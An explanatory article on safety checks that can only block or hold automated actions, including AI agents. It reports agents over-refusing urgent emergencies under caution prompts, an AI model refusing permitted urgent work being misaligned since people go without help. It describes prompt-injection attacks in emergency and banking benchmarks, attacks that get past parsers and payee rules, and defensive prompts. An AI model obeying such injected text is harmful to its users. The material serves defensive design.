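# Safety checks that can only block or downgrade an automated action

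## What a downgrade-only check is

A downgrade-only check is a safety check in an automated pipeline that can block or restrict a proposed action but can never approve or enlarge it. For example, it may stop a payment or hold it for a clerk, but it cannot release a payment that something else has stopped. Engineers use these checks in payment systems, prescribing software, trading systems and, more recently, AI agents. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools such as an email client or a command line.

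An automated system first makes a proposal, which is the action it would take if nothing intervened. One or more checks then examine the proposal and settle its outcome, and a separate component, the executor, acts on that outcome. The designer ranks the possible outcomes in advance from least to most restrictive, and this ranking is called the outcome order. Three outcomes are enough for most purposes: release (the action goes ahead), hold (it waits for a person or a later step) and block (it does not happen). *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, uses the same three outcomes for a payment desk.

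Write *a* for the proposal, *x* for the data available about it, and *o* for the outcome that stands before the check runs. A check is a function C that returns a new outcome, and it is downgrade-only if

C(a, x, o) ≥ o for every a, x and o,

where "≥" means "at least as restrictive as". With three outcomes, the condition permits six of the nine possible moves.

| Outcome before the check | The check may return | The check may never return |
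|---|---|---|
| release | release, hold, block | (nothing ruled out) |
| hold | hold, block | release |
| block | block | release, hold |

"For every" includes cases with malformed proposals or missing data. About one line of code is enough to meet this condition. Let v(a, x) be a verdict from any source, with a pass (the source raises no objection) counting as release. Then a check that returns the stricter of *o* and *v* is downgrade-only, even if *v* is decided by a coin toss. An engineer can therefore verify the property by reading that line, without knowing how good the verdicts are, but the property is no evidence that they are good.

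### The payment desk

The running example is a payment desk, with figures invented for illustration. The desk handles 10,000 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. Each fraudulent payment that goes through costs the desk 5,000. Each hold costs 15 in clerks' time and delay, whether or not it was justified, and each legitimate payment the desk blocks costs 200. With no check, the desk loses 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 a day.

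The desk now has one check, similar to the rules Handschuh and colleagues wrote for theirs. It blocks a payment if the receiving account is on a list of blocked accounts, holds it if the amount is above 5,000, and otherwise passes it. Three payments, also invented, arrive.

| Payment | Outcome before | Verdict of the check | Outcome after | What it really was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to a caterer the firm has used before | release | pass | release | legitimate |
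| 8,400 to a machinery supplier | release | hold | hold | legitimate |
| 5,000 to an account that nobody at the firm has paid before | hold | pass | hold | fraudulent |

The payment to the caterer goes through. The machinery payment is a false positive, meaning the check restricted an acceptable action. A clerk calls the buyer, confirms the order and releases the money, at a cost of 15. If someone had mistakenly put the supplier on the blocked list, the cost would have been 200. The clerk's authority to release payments is separate from the check and greater than any authority the check has.

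An earlier check had already held the 5,000 payment, because that check holds every first payment to a new account. The amount is exactly 5,000, which is not above the limit, and the account is on no list, so the desk's check finds no reason to restrict it. The payment stays on hold. Without the earlier check, the payment would have been marked for release, the desk's check would have left it that way, and the desk would have lost 5,000. That would have been a miss, which is an action that the check passed but should have restricted.

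### When the check itself breaks

A check can also fail to produce a verdict, for example because the service behind it times out or a language model replies with text that the program cannot parse. The check fails closed if the pipeline then restricts the action, and fails open if the pipeline lets the action through.

It is easy to build a check that fails open by accident, because a check that fails to answer raises no objection, just like one that finds no problem. Handschuh and colleagues report two cases from a hackathon in October 2026. One system recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes", and another recorded a reply in the wrong format as "clean". Their own design has a separate rule for each way the model can fail to answer, and every one of those rules holds the action. Other designers fail open on purpose. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compares ways of verifying what one AI agent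 hands to another. In its experiments, an unparseable verdict from the language-model checker counts as no flag, on the grounds that a monitor with no verdict would behave that way in practice. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), on verifying agents' commands before they run, describes a milder version. A check that cannot tell whether a command is valid abstains and the command runs, because a naive test of command-line options would reject some valid commands.

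If the payment desk's check is down for a whole day, failing closed can cost more than failing open. If the check fails closed, the desk holds all 10,000 payments, at a cost of 150,000. If it fails open, and nothing else stops the frauds, the desk loses its usual 100,000. Failing closed is cheaper only above 30 frauds a day, even if clerks catch every fraud among the held payments. Deliberate outages may still tip the balance towards failing closed, because a fraudster who can bring the check down will attempt more than the usual 20 frauds.

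### Where the idea comes from

Downgrade-only checks draw partly on an idea from computer security, the reference monitor, which is a component that every access to data must go through. The usual source is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The system must always invoke the monitor, unauthorised people must not be able to modify it, and someone must be able to inspect it well enough to judge whether it works. A downgrade-only check must meet the same three requirements. A perfect check on one payment channel cannot stop payments through a second channel that bypasses it, so the check's coverage (the share of routes to execution that pass through it) matters as much as its logic.

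The other ingredient is the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, crediting E. Glaser with suggesting it ten years earlier. Under this principle, nobody has access by default, and the system identifies the conditions under which it grants access. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism which grants permission tends to fail by refusing it, which someone soon notices, while a mechanism which excludes tends to fail by letting things through, which can go unnoticed for a long time. A downgrade-only check excludes, so it doesn't satisfy the principle by itself, though people often cite the principle in favour of checks that block. Something outside the check must supply the cautious default, such as a rule that the desk releases no payment until a verdict has arrived.

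Process plants, such as chemical plants, have a device called a trip that behaves much more like a downgrade-only check. A control system continuously adjusts the plant's valves and pumps. The trip is a separate circuit that measures one quantity, for example the pressure in a vessel, and shuts the plant down when that quantity crosses a set limit. The trip cannot start the plant or raise its output, and an operator has to reset the trip after a shutdown.

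### Three properties called "monotonic"

Writers on these checks often use the word "monotonic", but they use it for at least three different properties. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

A downgrade-only check can keep the verdict on a proposed action the same or make it stricter, but can never loosen it. (Mathematicians would call such a function inflationary. "Monotone" describes functions that preserve order, which is a different requirement.) Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a page of vendor documentation with working code, gives a simple example. A language model classifies a user's post as safe, review or block. Fixed rules then search the text for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words. A match changes the classification to block, and the function has no branch that changes block back to safe. In the sample run, the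 model classifies a friendly product comment as safe, but the rules find an email address in it and block the post. The new verdict includes the model's original reasoning for later audit.

A gate can also be monotonic in its evidence. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, a preprint on agents that act on screenshots and web pages, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) require a certificate with a trust label for each fact that an action depends on, such as who the recipient of an email is. They prove that lowering trust labels can only change the gate's decision from allow to block. In a replay that replaced ideal certificates with a parser's, 117 decisions changed, all from allow to block. The proof does not protect against a parser that attaches the wrong label, and in a stress test, attacks that removed or renamed metadata fields got past the parser 428 times out of 600. Zhang and colleagues say that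 the monotonicity result follows from the abstract definition of the gate and does not show that a deployed system is robust.

In other systems, the rule set is monotonic over time. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose changes to the list of tool calls that an agent may make. Changes that narrow the list take effect automatically, while changes that widen it need explicit approval, a property they call monotonic confinement. Ideally a person gives that approval, but Progent also offers a setting that approves every widening automatically, which removes the guarantee. Confinement also doesn't ensure that the starting list is a good one. *The Same Zero* (2026), which sorts agent defences by the kind of guarantee behind them, therefore grades Progent's gate and its confinement separately. It counts the gate as a policy that rests on its designer's judgement,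 and only the confinement as backed by a theorem.

### Approvers, averages and rewriting

An approver is a component that must allow an action before it can run. Removing an approver from the pipeline stops every action, whereas removing a downgrade-only check lets through the actions it would have stopped. Zhang and colleagues' gate is monotonic in its evidence, but it is an approver rather than a downgrade-only check, because the executor may act only when the gate returns "allow".

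The same detector can serve either role, depending on what the pipeline does with its result. *POLAR* (2026) tests whether an agent could undo an action by searching for a sequence of calls that would reverse it, and offers three policies for using the result. One is a downgrade-only check, which refuses any change-making call if the search finds no complete reversal or scores the reversal below 0.80. Another is not downgrade-only, because it approves a call despite the search's result if it finds a word of consent in the user's recent messages. The third only logs the result, so it meets the definition trivially but blocks nothing.

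Whether a check is downgrade-only also depends on where one draws the component's boundary. *CARE* (2026) scores an agent's shell commands and sorts them into allow, warn and deny. Most of the commands in the warn band go to a language model, which decides between allow and deny and is instructed to deny when unsure. CARE as a whole can only restrict, because it receives commands that would otherwise have run and either lets them run or stops them. But its last stage can turn a warning into an allow, so that stage is not downgrade-only. Someone who audits CARE only as a whole will miss that an attacker could get a command allowed by persuading the model.

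A more common way to lose a veto is to add up or average the checks' scores. Suppose three checks each score a payment 1 for "no objection" or 0 for "stop", and the desk releases anything with an average of 0.6 or more. If one check scores a payment 0 and the other two score it 1, the average is 0.67 and the payment goes out. Besanson (2026) works out in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, a single-author preprint, that a weighted sum can admit an action against one check's veto exactly when the other checks' weighted scores can reach the threshold without it. With a threshold of 0.7, every veto in the example would hold. An average is therefore not always unsafe, but its safety depends on a threshold that somebody may later change for other reasons. Taking the strictest verdict, as deny-overrides rules do, avoids this risk because it uses no threshold.

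A rewriting check changes the proposed action, while a downgrade-only check only assesses it. In Besanson's example, an ordering agent uses a unit cost that looks corrupt, and a control substitutes a trusted figure. The new cost changes the quantity the agent orders and therefore the order's value, which can now exceed a spending cap that the original order was within. The control was meant to make the action safer, but the order that runs was never checked against the cap. Even a simple reduction, such as paying 5,000 of an 8,400 invoice, creates a new action that nobody proposed.

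### Why a pass is not an approval

A pass means only that one check, testing one condition, found no reason to restrict the action. *Look Before You Leap* explains that, for a shell command, its verifier confirms that the program exists, that the line parses and that the program accepts each option. The verifier does not judge whether the change is the one the user needed, so a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder passes.

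Pipelines go wrong here when they treat passing a check as approval. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a security architecture for agents, a rule engine first gives each tool call a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the call is approved without running either of the two later tiers, which both use a language-model judge. This saves money on easy cases, but if the rule engine misses a risky call, the later tiers have no chance to catch it.

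People make the same mistake. Suppose the desk's check stops half of the frauds (another invented figure) and hardly any legitimate payments. If 2 in 1,000 payments were fraudulent before the check, about 1 in 1,000 of those that pass still are, so a pass raises the chance that a payment is legitimate from 99.8 to 99.9 per cent. A clerk who skips the call to the payer because "the system cleared it" may well let through more fraud than the check stops.

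## Deciding which outcome is the safer one

A downgrade-only check moves actions towards more restrictive outcomes, so it makes a system safer only if those outcomes are also less harmful. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so the designer has to write down how much harm each outcome would do in each possible situation. For the payment desk, the invented losses per payment are as follows.

| Outcome | If the payment is legitimate | If it is fraudulent | Worst case |
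|---|---|---|---|
| release | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| hold | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| block | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Moving a payment from release to hold or block greatly lowers the worst case. Moving it from hold to block raises the worst case from 15 to 200, even though a downgrade-only check is allowed to make that move. But the row for hold assumes that clerks recognise every fraud. If they wrongly release one held fraud in ten, a held fraud costs 15 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 515 on average, which is more than the worst figure for block. So whether hold or block is safer depends on how well clerks recognise fraud and, for any particular payment, on the probability of fraud, which a later section covers.

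### Three conditions for letting the strictest verdict win

Handschuh and colleagues describe a design called the Fail-Safe Union, in which rules and a language model each give a verdict on a case and the strictest verdict stands. They recommend it under three conditions:

- The outcomes have an order of risk, and a mistake towards the strict side costs much less than a mistake towards the lenient side.
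- The sources look at different things, so they don't fail on the same cases.
- The cautious outcome is not final, because a held case goes on to a person or a later step.

They advise against using checks that can only block or downgrade an action when wrongly restricting the action is about as bad as wrongly allowing it, or when the stricter outcome is itself harmful, as in their example of a withheld emergency call.

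The payment desk usually meets the condition about costs, since a needless hold costs 15 and a released fraud costs over 300 times as much. Individual payments can still be exceptions. For example, if holding a legitimate payment makes the firm miss the completion date of a property purchase and forfeit a deposit of 50,000 (also an invented figure), the hold costs ten times as much as releasing a fraudulent payment.

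The design gains more when its checks draw on different sources. Two checks that read the same fields for the same warning signs will miss the same frauds, and the second mostly adds false positives. In Handschuh and colleagues' example, the rules read the amount and the account number, while the model reads the purpose line, where a fraudster might claim that the chief executive has approved the transfer by phone. An invoice experiment described later gives an idea of how much two such sources can gain together.

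A block is final, so strictly speaking it fails the condition that the cautious outcome must not be final. But their program holds a payment when the model gives no usable answer, so it seems sensible to read the condition as applying to whatever outcome the system uses when it is unsure. Whether a design meets the condition depends largely on having staff to review the holds, because a payment that nobody reviews is effectively blocked.

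The measurements Handschuh and colleagues cite for this design come from invoice payment and the redaction of personal data, where too much restriction does fairly little harm. Evidence on cases where stopping is dangerous has to come from other fields.

### Emergency dispatch

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026), a preprint, tested AI agents in a simulated emergency control room. The agents could dispatch units, send public alerts, look up citizens' records and pass a case to a person. The scenarios combined text from real emergency calls and disaster messages with real attack texts. One kind of attack was an instruction to record an emergency as resolved and send nobody.

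The experiment compared three set-ups. In the first, the agent had no added defence. In the second, a caution prompt told it to escalate instead of acting when in doubt. The third used a trust gate, which searches the untrusted text for known attack phrases and, if it finds any, holds any consequential tool call for a person. This set-up also had a prompt that marked untrusted text as data and told the agent not to follow instructions inside it.

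| Model | Defence | Urgent cases refused | Attacks that succeeded | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 37.5% | 2.7% | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | caution prompt | 65.0% | 1.8% | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | trust gate | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 44.4% | 3.7% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | caution prompt | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | trust gate | 44.4% | 3.7% | 1.00 |
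| GPT-5 | none | 62.5% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | caution prompt | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.60 |
| GPT-5 | trust gate | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0.60 |

The harm score charges the agent a cost for each real emergency it fails to deal with and another for each unwarranted action, and averages the total over all scenarios. Yusuf and colleagues derive a simple balance from it. Let *N* be the number of scenarios, *R* the set of emergencies that the agent refuses only because of the added caution, *cᵢ* the cost of missing emergency *i*, and *Δ* the attack harm that caution prevents, averaged over all scenarios. If caution changes nothing else, then

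harm with caution − harm without = (1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ* − *Δ*, with the sum taken over *R*.

Caution therefore helps only if it prevents more harm from attacks than it causes by refusing to act in real emergencies. With Sonnet, the caution prompt prevented one successful attack and, judging by the percentages, made the agent refuse to act in five more of the nine emergencies.

These are small numbers. Haiku ran on all 190 scenarios, but the two larger models ran on only 45, and their refusal rates of 100 per cent seem to come from eight or nine emergencies each. Haiku's result is firmer because it comes from 40 emergencies, of which Haiku refused 26 with the caution prompt and 15 without it. The cost weights are provisional, since Yusuf and colleagues still plan to have a panel calibrate them. No agent took an unwarranted action on the ambiguous but harmless reports, so the experiment provides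 little evidence about the false alarms that caution might prevent.

The trust gate can only downgrade actions, so it can't explain why GPT-5 refused fewer emergencies with it. Yusuf and colleagues credit the accompanying prompt for that kind of improvement. They also prove that the gate adds no refusals when the text contains none of its attack phrases, which follows directly from how it works. The caution prompt doesn't depend on attack phrases and restricts the agent whenever it is in doubt.

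The gate's good scores against attacks reflect real protection only if someone answers the holds, because the benchmark counts an attack as contained once the gate has passed the call to a person. An attacker who wants to stop an ambulance from coming could include a phrase that the gate recognises. The gate would then hold the dispatch, and in a busy control room the ambulance might not come.

The same problem has occurred outside simulations. In a study published in 2010, researchers ended a trial of a nearly hard-stop medication alert early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

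### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at about 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. These details come from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and published in redacted form.

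The software could respond to a collision by pulling over out of traffic or by stopping and staying where it was. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent found that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision because the laser sensors had almost no view of the pedestrian just beforehand. It therefore pulled over, as it was designed to do after less severe collisions. The map also had the edge of the outermost lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop even though the taxi was already in that lane. Cruise reported that its corrected software would have kept the taxi where it was.

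The taxi pulled over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only describes a stable stopped state, in which the risk need not be minimal. He argues that the taxi should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. It was already moving by the time they connected to it.

A cruder safeguard limited the injury. It never identified a pedestrian, but when one wheel turned out of step with the others, it put the taxi into a degraded state that required it to stop. Koopman notes that without this safeguard, the taxi might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. In this case the safeguard worked much like a downgrade-only check, and it helped because standing still was the safer outcome.

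Standing still is not always safer, though. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had separately investigated Cruise vehicles that stopped in the road or braked too hard. The agency concluded in its *ODI Resume* (2024) that the risk from a stopped vehicle depended heavily on where it stood, and none of the stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. Hard braking had contributed to 10 crashes, 4 of which injured a vulnerable road user. The agency counted 7,632 hard-braking events without judging whether each was appropriate, so these figures do not give a crash rate for needless braking. But they suggest that moving into a restrictive outcome can be riskier than the outcome itself. A table of losses like the one for the payment desk should therefore include losses from that transition.

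### When holds pile up

A fleet of driverless taxis also shows how a hold can stop being safe. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. Some of the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

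Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This larger outage triggered requests from many taxis at once. Waymo eventually paused the service and instructed its taxis to pull over. It has since been sending them information about outages so that they request confirmation less often.

The same arithmetic applies to a payment desk. Suppose (again with invented figures) that clerks can clear 400 holds a day and usually receive 300. After news of a new fraud, the checks hold 900 payments a day for three days, leaving a backlog of 1,500. Once new holds return to 300 a day, the clerks can clear only 100 from the backlog each day, so they need 15 more days to catch up. Many of those payments will miss their deadlines.

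Every hold therefore needs a time limit and an outcome for when the limit runs out. At the payment desk, that might mean blocking the payment and sending the payer a message. In a control room, it should probably mean sending the ambulance.

A broken check can cause the same kind of flood. Instead of failing closed, Handschuh and colleagues suggest a "rule floor", where the system uses the rules' verdict alone and records that the model was absent. They recommend this where holding everything during an outage would cost more than the errors the rules alone would miss. By the previous section's calculation, holding all of the desk's payments for a day costs 150,000. If the rules alone stopped half of the frauds, a day without the model would cost 50,000 in fraud plus the cost of the usual false positives, so the rule floor would be much cheaper. Like failing open, though, the rule floor is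 less suitable where someone might cause an outage deliberately.

### Laws against automated denial

Health insurers in the United States use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether they will pay for it. A refusal can look like the cautious outcome to an insurer because it avoids an unjustified payment, but it is the dangerous outcome for a patient who needs the treatment.

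California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, puts the risk to the patient first. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and a licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Denying, delaying and modifying care correspond closely to checks that block, hold and rewrite an action. The ban does not cover approvals, so an insurer can still let software approve routine requests.

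Other states have passed similar laws. Texas's SB 815, which took effect in September 2025, bars automated systems from wholly or partly making a decision against the patient. Arizona's HB 2175, which takes effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review a denial personally before the insurer issues it.

These laws reverse the order of outcomes for someone building a check. Denial is the action that needs checking, and the order runs from denial, through referral to a clinician, to approval. A check may move a case towards approval but never towards denial. As a result, the insurer will pay for some unnecessary treatments, some of which may harm patients, but the laws treat this as the lesser risk.

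### Comparing the fallbacks

A block is a good fallback when the action can wait or the person can try again, and when somebody finds out about it. A shopper whose card payment fails can usually pay another way. A supplier who never learns that its invoice was blocked may stop delivering.

A hold keeps more options open, but only until the deadline, and it needs staff who can judge the case correctly in time. It suits payments to new accounts better than decisions a moving vehicle must make within seconds.

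Reducing an action's amount or scope works when the harm shrinks with the size of the action and the smaller action still makes sense on its own. For example, a search of citizens' records can be limited to the two fields an agent needs. Reduction can fail in trading, where a trader may buy one asset and sell another so that their risks cancel out. A check that halves only one of the orders leaves the trader more exposed than before. The Cruise pull-over was also a reduced form of driving, short and slow, but it did serious harm because it came at the wrong time.

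AI developers can also hand a flagged request to a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons sometimes interrupted harmless conversations. Users could continue those conversations with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky in that area. With GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI began automatically sending some requests that its systems had flagged as a cyber risk to the older GPT-5.2.

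Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger lies in what a capable model could help someone do. A user who triggers the filter by mistake still gets an answer, so a false positive does less harm than if the system had refused. The fallback makes much less sense when the danger is that the model will make a mistake, because a weaker model may make more mistakes when it reads a prescription or acts on an email, and hidden instructions may fool it more easily. The weaker model also produces a new proposal, which has to go through the same checks. Users need to know about the switch, or they may trust the answer more than they should.

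### When no single order exists

Sometimes neither of two outcomes is stricter than the other. Suppose one check at the payment desk would allow 5,000 of an 8,400 invoice to be paid today, and another would allow the full amount tomorrow. One outcome is at least as restrictive as another if its maximum payment is no larger and its earliest payment time is no earlier. This is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, including this one. To respect both checks, the desk pays the smaller amount at the later time, which here means 5,000 tomorrow. If a part payment would be useless to the supplier, the desk should hold the whole invoice instead.

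If the safer outcome differs between kinds of action, each kind can have its own ordering of outcomes. A public alert and an ambulance dispatch shouldn't share a rule that restriction is safer. For dispatch, it helps to apply the check to closing the case. One attack in SentryBench asked the agent to record an emergency as resolved. The check could hold that closure without stopping the ambulance. But a check only examines what an agent proposes, so it can't catch an agent that never acts on a call. The control room also needs a timer that alerts someone, or sends a unit, when a call has gone unanswered for too long.

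In other cases, which outcome is safer depends on a fact the system may get wrong, such as whether someone is under the car. The designer then has to choose which outcome to use when that fact is uncertain. Koopman's proposal amounts to keeping the car stopped until a person has looked. Waymo's experience is a reason to have enough people available to look.

When it is unclear which outcome is safer, Handschuh and colleagues suggest leaving the disagreement unresolved and giving the case to a person. In a related design, which they call Division by Competence, rules decide the cases they cover. A language model assesses each remaining case, and a human officer receives its assessment as a non-binding note. They warn against using the model's confidence to decide which cases need a person, and prefer signs such as a missing fact or a conflict between rules. They have tried this design in only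 one demonstration run, and did not measure how many cases reach the officer or how often the officer is right.

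## Writing the condition that the check tests

The payment desk wants to stop fraud, but fraud depends on the intent of the person behind a payment, which the check can't measure. It can only test the data it has, such as whether the amount is above 5,000. Every such condition is an imperfect proxy for the harm. The table lists four common faults in these conditions, with invented examples from the desk.

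| Fault | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | The check holds payments above 5,000, and a fraudster asks for exactly 5,000 | misses |
| Too broad | The check holds every payment with "urgent" in the purpose line | false positives |
| Out of date | The desk set the limit when a typical invoice was 1,000, and a typical invoice is now 4,800 | false positives that grow each year |
| Outside its scope | The desk wrote the limit for supplier invoices, and someone applies it to salaries too | false positives every payday |

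Misses are harder to notice than false positives, much as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. A supplier whose payment is on hold will call, but a fraud that the check passed may stay hidden until someone reconciles the accounts.

### Exact and judged conditions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an assistant that sends emails and money. One rule caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day. Another forbids it to send anything after the user revokes its access. A program can test both exactly, by comparing numbers or looking up a flag. A third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, and the classifier or language model that decides will sometimes be wrong.

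An exact condition goes wrong only if someone wrote the wrong condition, programmed it badly or supplied it with wrong facts. A judged condition can go wrong in all those ways, and the judgment itself can also be mistaken, so it helps to split a rule and test the exact part first. In the email example, a message to an approved recipient never needs to go to the classifier, so the classifier can't wrongly stop it.

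Some rules are exact but unsuitable for a check that runs before each action. Ray proves that such a check can fully enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some particular action. A cap on transfers meets this requirement because one identifiable transfer breaks it. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails it because nobody knows when the payment goes out whether the confirmation will come, and by the time it seems overdue the money has gone. The designer could instead require the confirmation first, or hold new payments while an earlier one has gone unconfirmed for more than a day.

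### How many written rules are exact

A rule has to be written down before anyone can turn it into a condition. The preprint *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety rules, and in another 19 it received only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word. Only seven included verifiable rules.

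Hong and colleagues then examined whether ordinary program code could enforce each rule in three benchmarks. τ²-bench tests customer-service agents, CAR-bench tests a voice assistant in a car, and MedAgentBench tests an assistant for medical records. Because MedAgentBench had no safety rules, the researchers had language models write some, so its figures are weaker evidence about the rules a hospital would use.

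| Benchmark | Rules | Enforceable exactly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

All but five of the 93 needed only simple code, such as a test that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Some of the mechanisms go beyond a downgrade-only check, for example by replacing the agent's message with a fixed template.

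The rules that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing it with an exact check, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can test that without the judge's mistakes, but the condition is too strict, because a customer who writes "I want my money back" has asked for compensation and still gets nothing.

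The researchers also ran agents on all three benchmarks, first with the rules only in the agents' instructions and then with code enforcing the rules that were exact.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, instructions only | Task success, instructions only | Task success, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
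| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement necessarily reduced violations to zero, because the same code defined and blocked them, so the zero is no evidence that the rules capture the harm. Task success is a more informative measure. It never fell, although critics of such checks expect them to make agents less useful. The gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not on τ²-bench. Hong and colleagues think the error message helps because it identifies the broken rule, and the agent can then try something permitted.

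For MedAgentBench, the team enforced only 23 of the 34 suitable rules. Ten of the other 11 required medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as which dosage units suit which drug, so a programmer alone could not have written those conditions, however exact they were.

### Where the facts should come from

An exact condition can still fail if an attacker controls the information it uses. Suppose a check requires the payer's confirmation but accepts an AI agent's statement that the payer has confirmed. An attacker can then pass the check by misleading the agent.

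*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026, preprint) describes a system that turns a written policy into exact rules on an agent's tool calls. The rules take facts only from fields in tool results and from the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. If the agent reads a document that says "the account holder has approved this transfer" and believes it, the transfer still doesn't count as approved. Each approval covers only one attempt, so if a transfer fails, the agent has to ask again before retrying.

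Yu and colleagues tested this on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the data an agent reads. The attack succeeded in 134 of 288 trials without the rules and in none with them. In a harder version, the hidden text also claimed that the holder had approved the change and that the payee was known, and the rules reduced successes from 50 of 144 trials to none. In 183 of the 432 trials with the rules active, the agent still attempted a call with the attacker's account or password, and the rules blocked it each time. The result is weaker than an independent test because the researchers wrote the harder attack themselves, as well as the policy, which AgentDojo doesn't provide.

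The same trials exposed a condition that was too narrow. The rules allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of the 288 trials, the agent followed the hidden instruction but sent the money to a known payee, and the payment went through. The rules had used whether the payee was known as a proxy for whether the user had asked for the payment. A better condition would tie each payment to a particular request, but Yu and colleagues have not yet tried this.

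Neither permitted source is reliable on every question. Users are the authority on what they want, but they may misstate what the records contain. In one τ²-bench task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In the workshop paper *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), agents with checks that read the booking database handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without the checks. Tool results are risky wherever an attacker can write to them. The attacks on NOMOS made claims in running text and did not alter the structured fields that its rules read. Attacks on such fields usually succeeded in the stress test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

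The wording of a condition also determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Hold the payment if the account is on the fraud list" fails open, meaning that every payment passes if the list doesn't load. "Hold the payment unless the account is on the list of accounts we have paid before" fails closed, because every payment is held if that list doesn't load. Yu and colleagues prefer the "unless" form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

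### From a written rule to a working one

A clear sentence in a policy can still become a faulty condition. Yu and colleagues had a language model propose rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, then used an ordinary program to check the rules for structural defects. The program found defects in 29 of 79 airline proposals and 7 of 53 retail proposals. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start, and one proposed rule blocked every tool until that was done. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule. A proposed airline rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

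The program finds these defects without a language model by comparing the rule with the list of tools, the inputs each tool accepts, and a table showing which tools can satisfy which conditions. In a separate trial without these comparisons, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also run without errors and still block the wrong actions. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations that had ended successfully, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. When they applied the same condition to restoring a customer's phone line, it refused none of 44 calls. The condition was sound but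 had been attached to the wrong tool. A payment desk with a few months of records can run the same test on a new rule before switching it on.

Replay will not reveal every fault. Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but another clause allows customers to move to a better cabin. The rule refused these upgrades too, and too few of the recorded calls involved them for replay to flag it. Comparing the rules with a reference set that the researchers had written by hand didn't reveal the error either, because that set contained the same misreading. Another language model found the error when it reviewed individual refusals against the full policy.

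Repairing a narrow condition can make it too broad. On AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, one rule tested an input called "recipient", but the tools it guarded had no input with that name, so the rule never fired, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 trials. A repaired version tested every input that names a target, and no attack got through. But the agent's success rate on tasks with no attack dropped from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent, because much legitimate work involves people and channels that the user never named.

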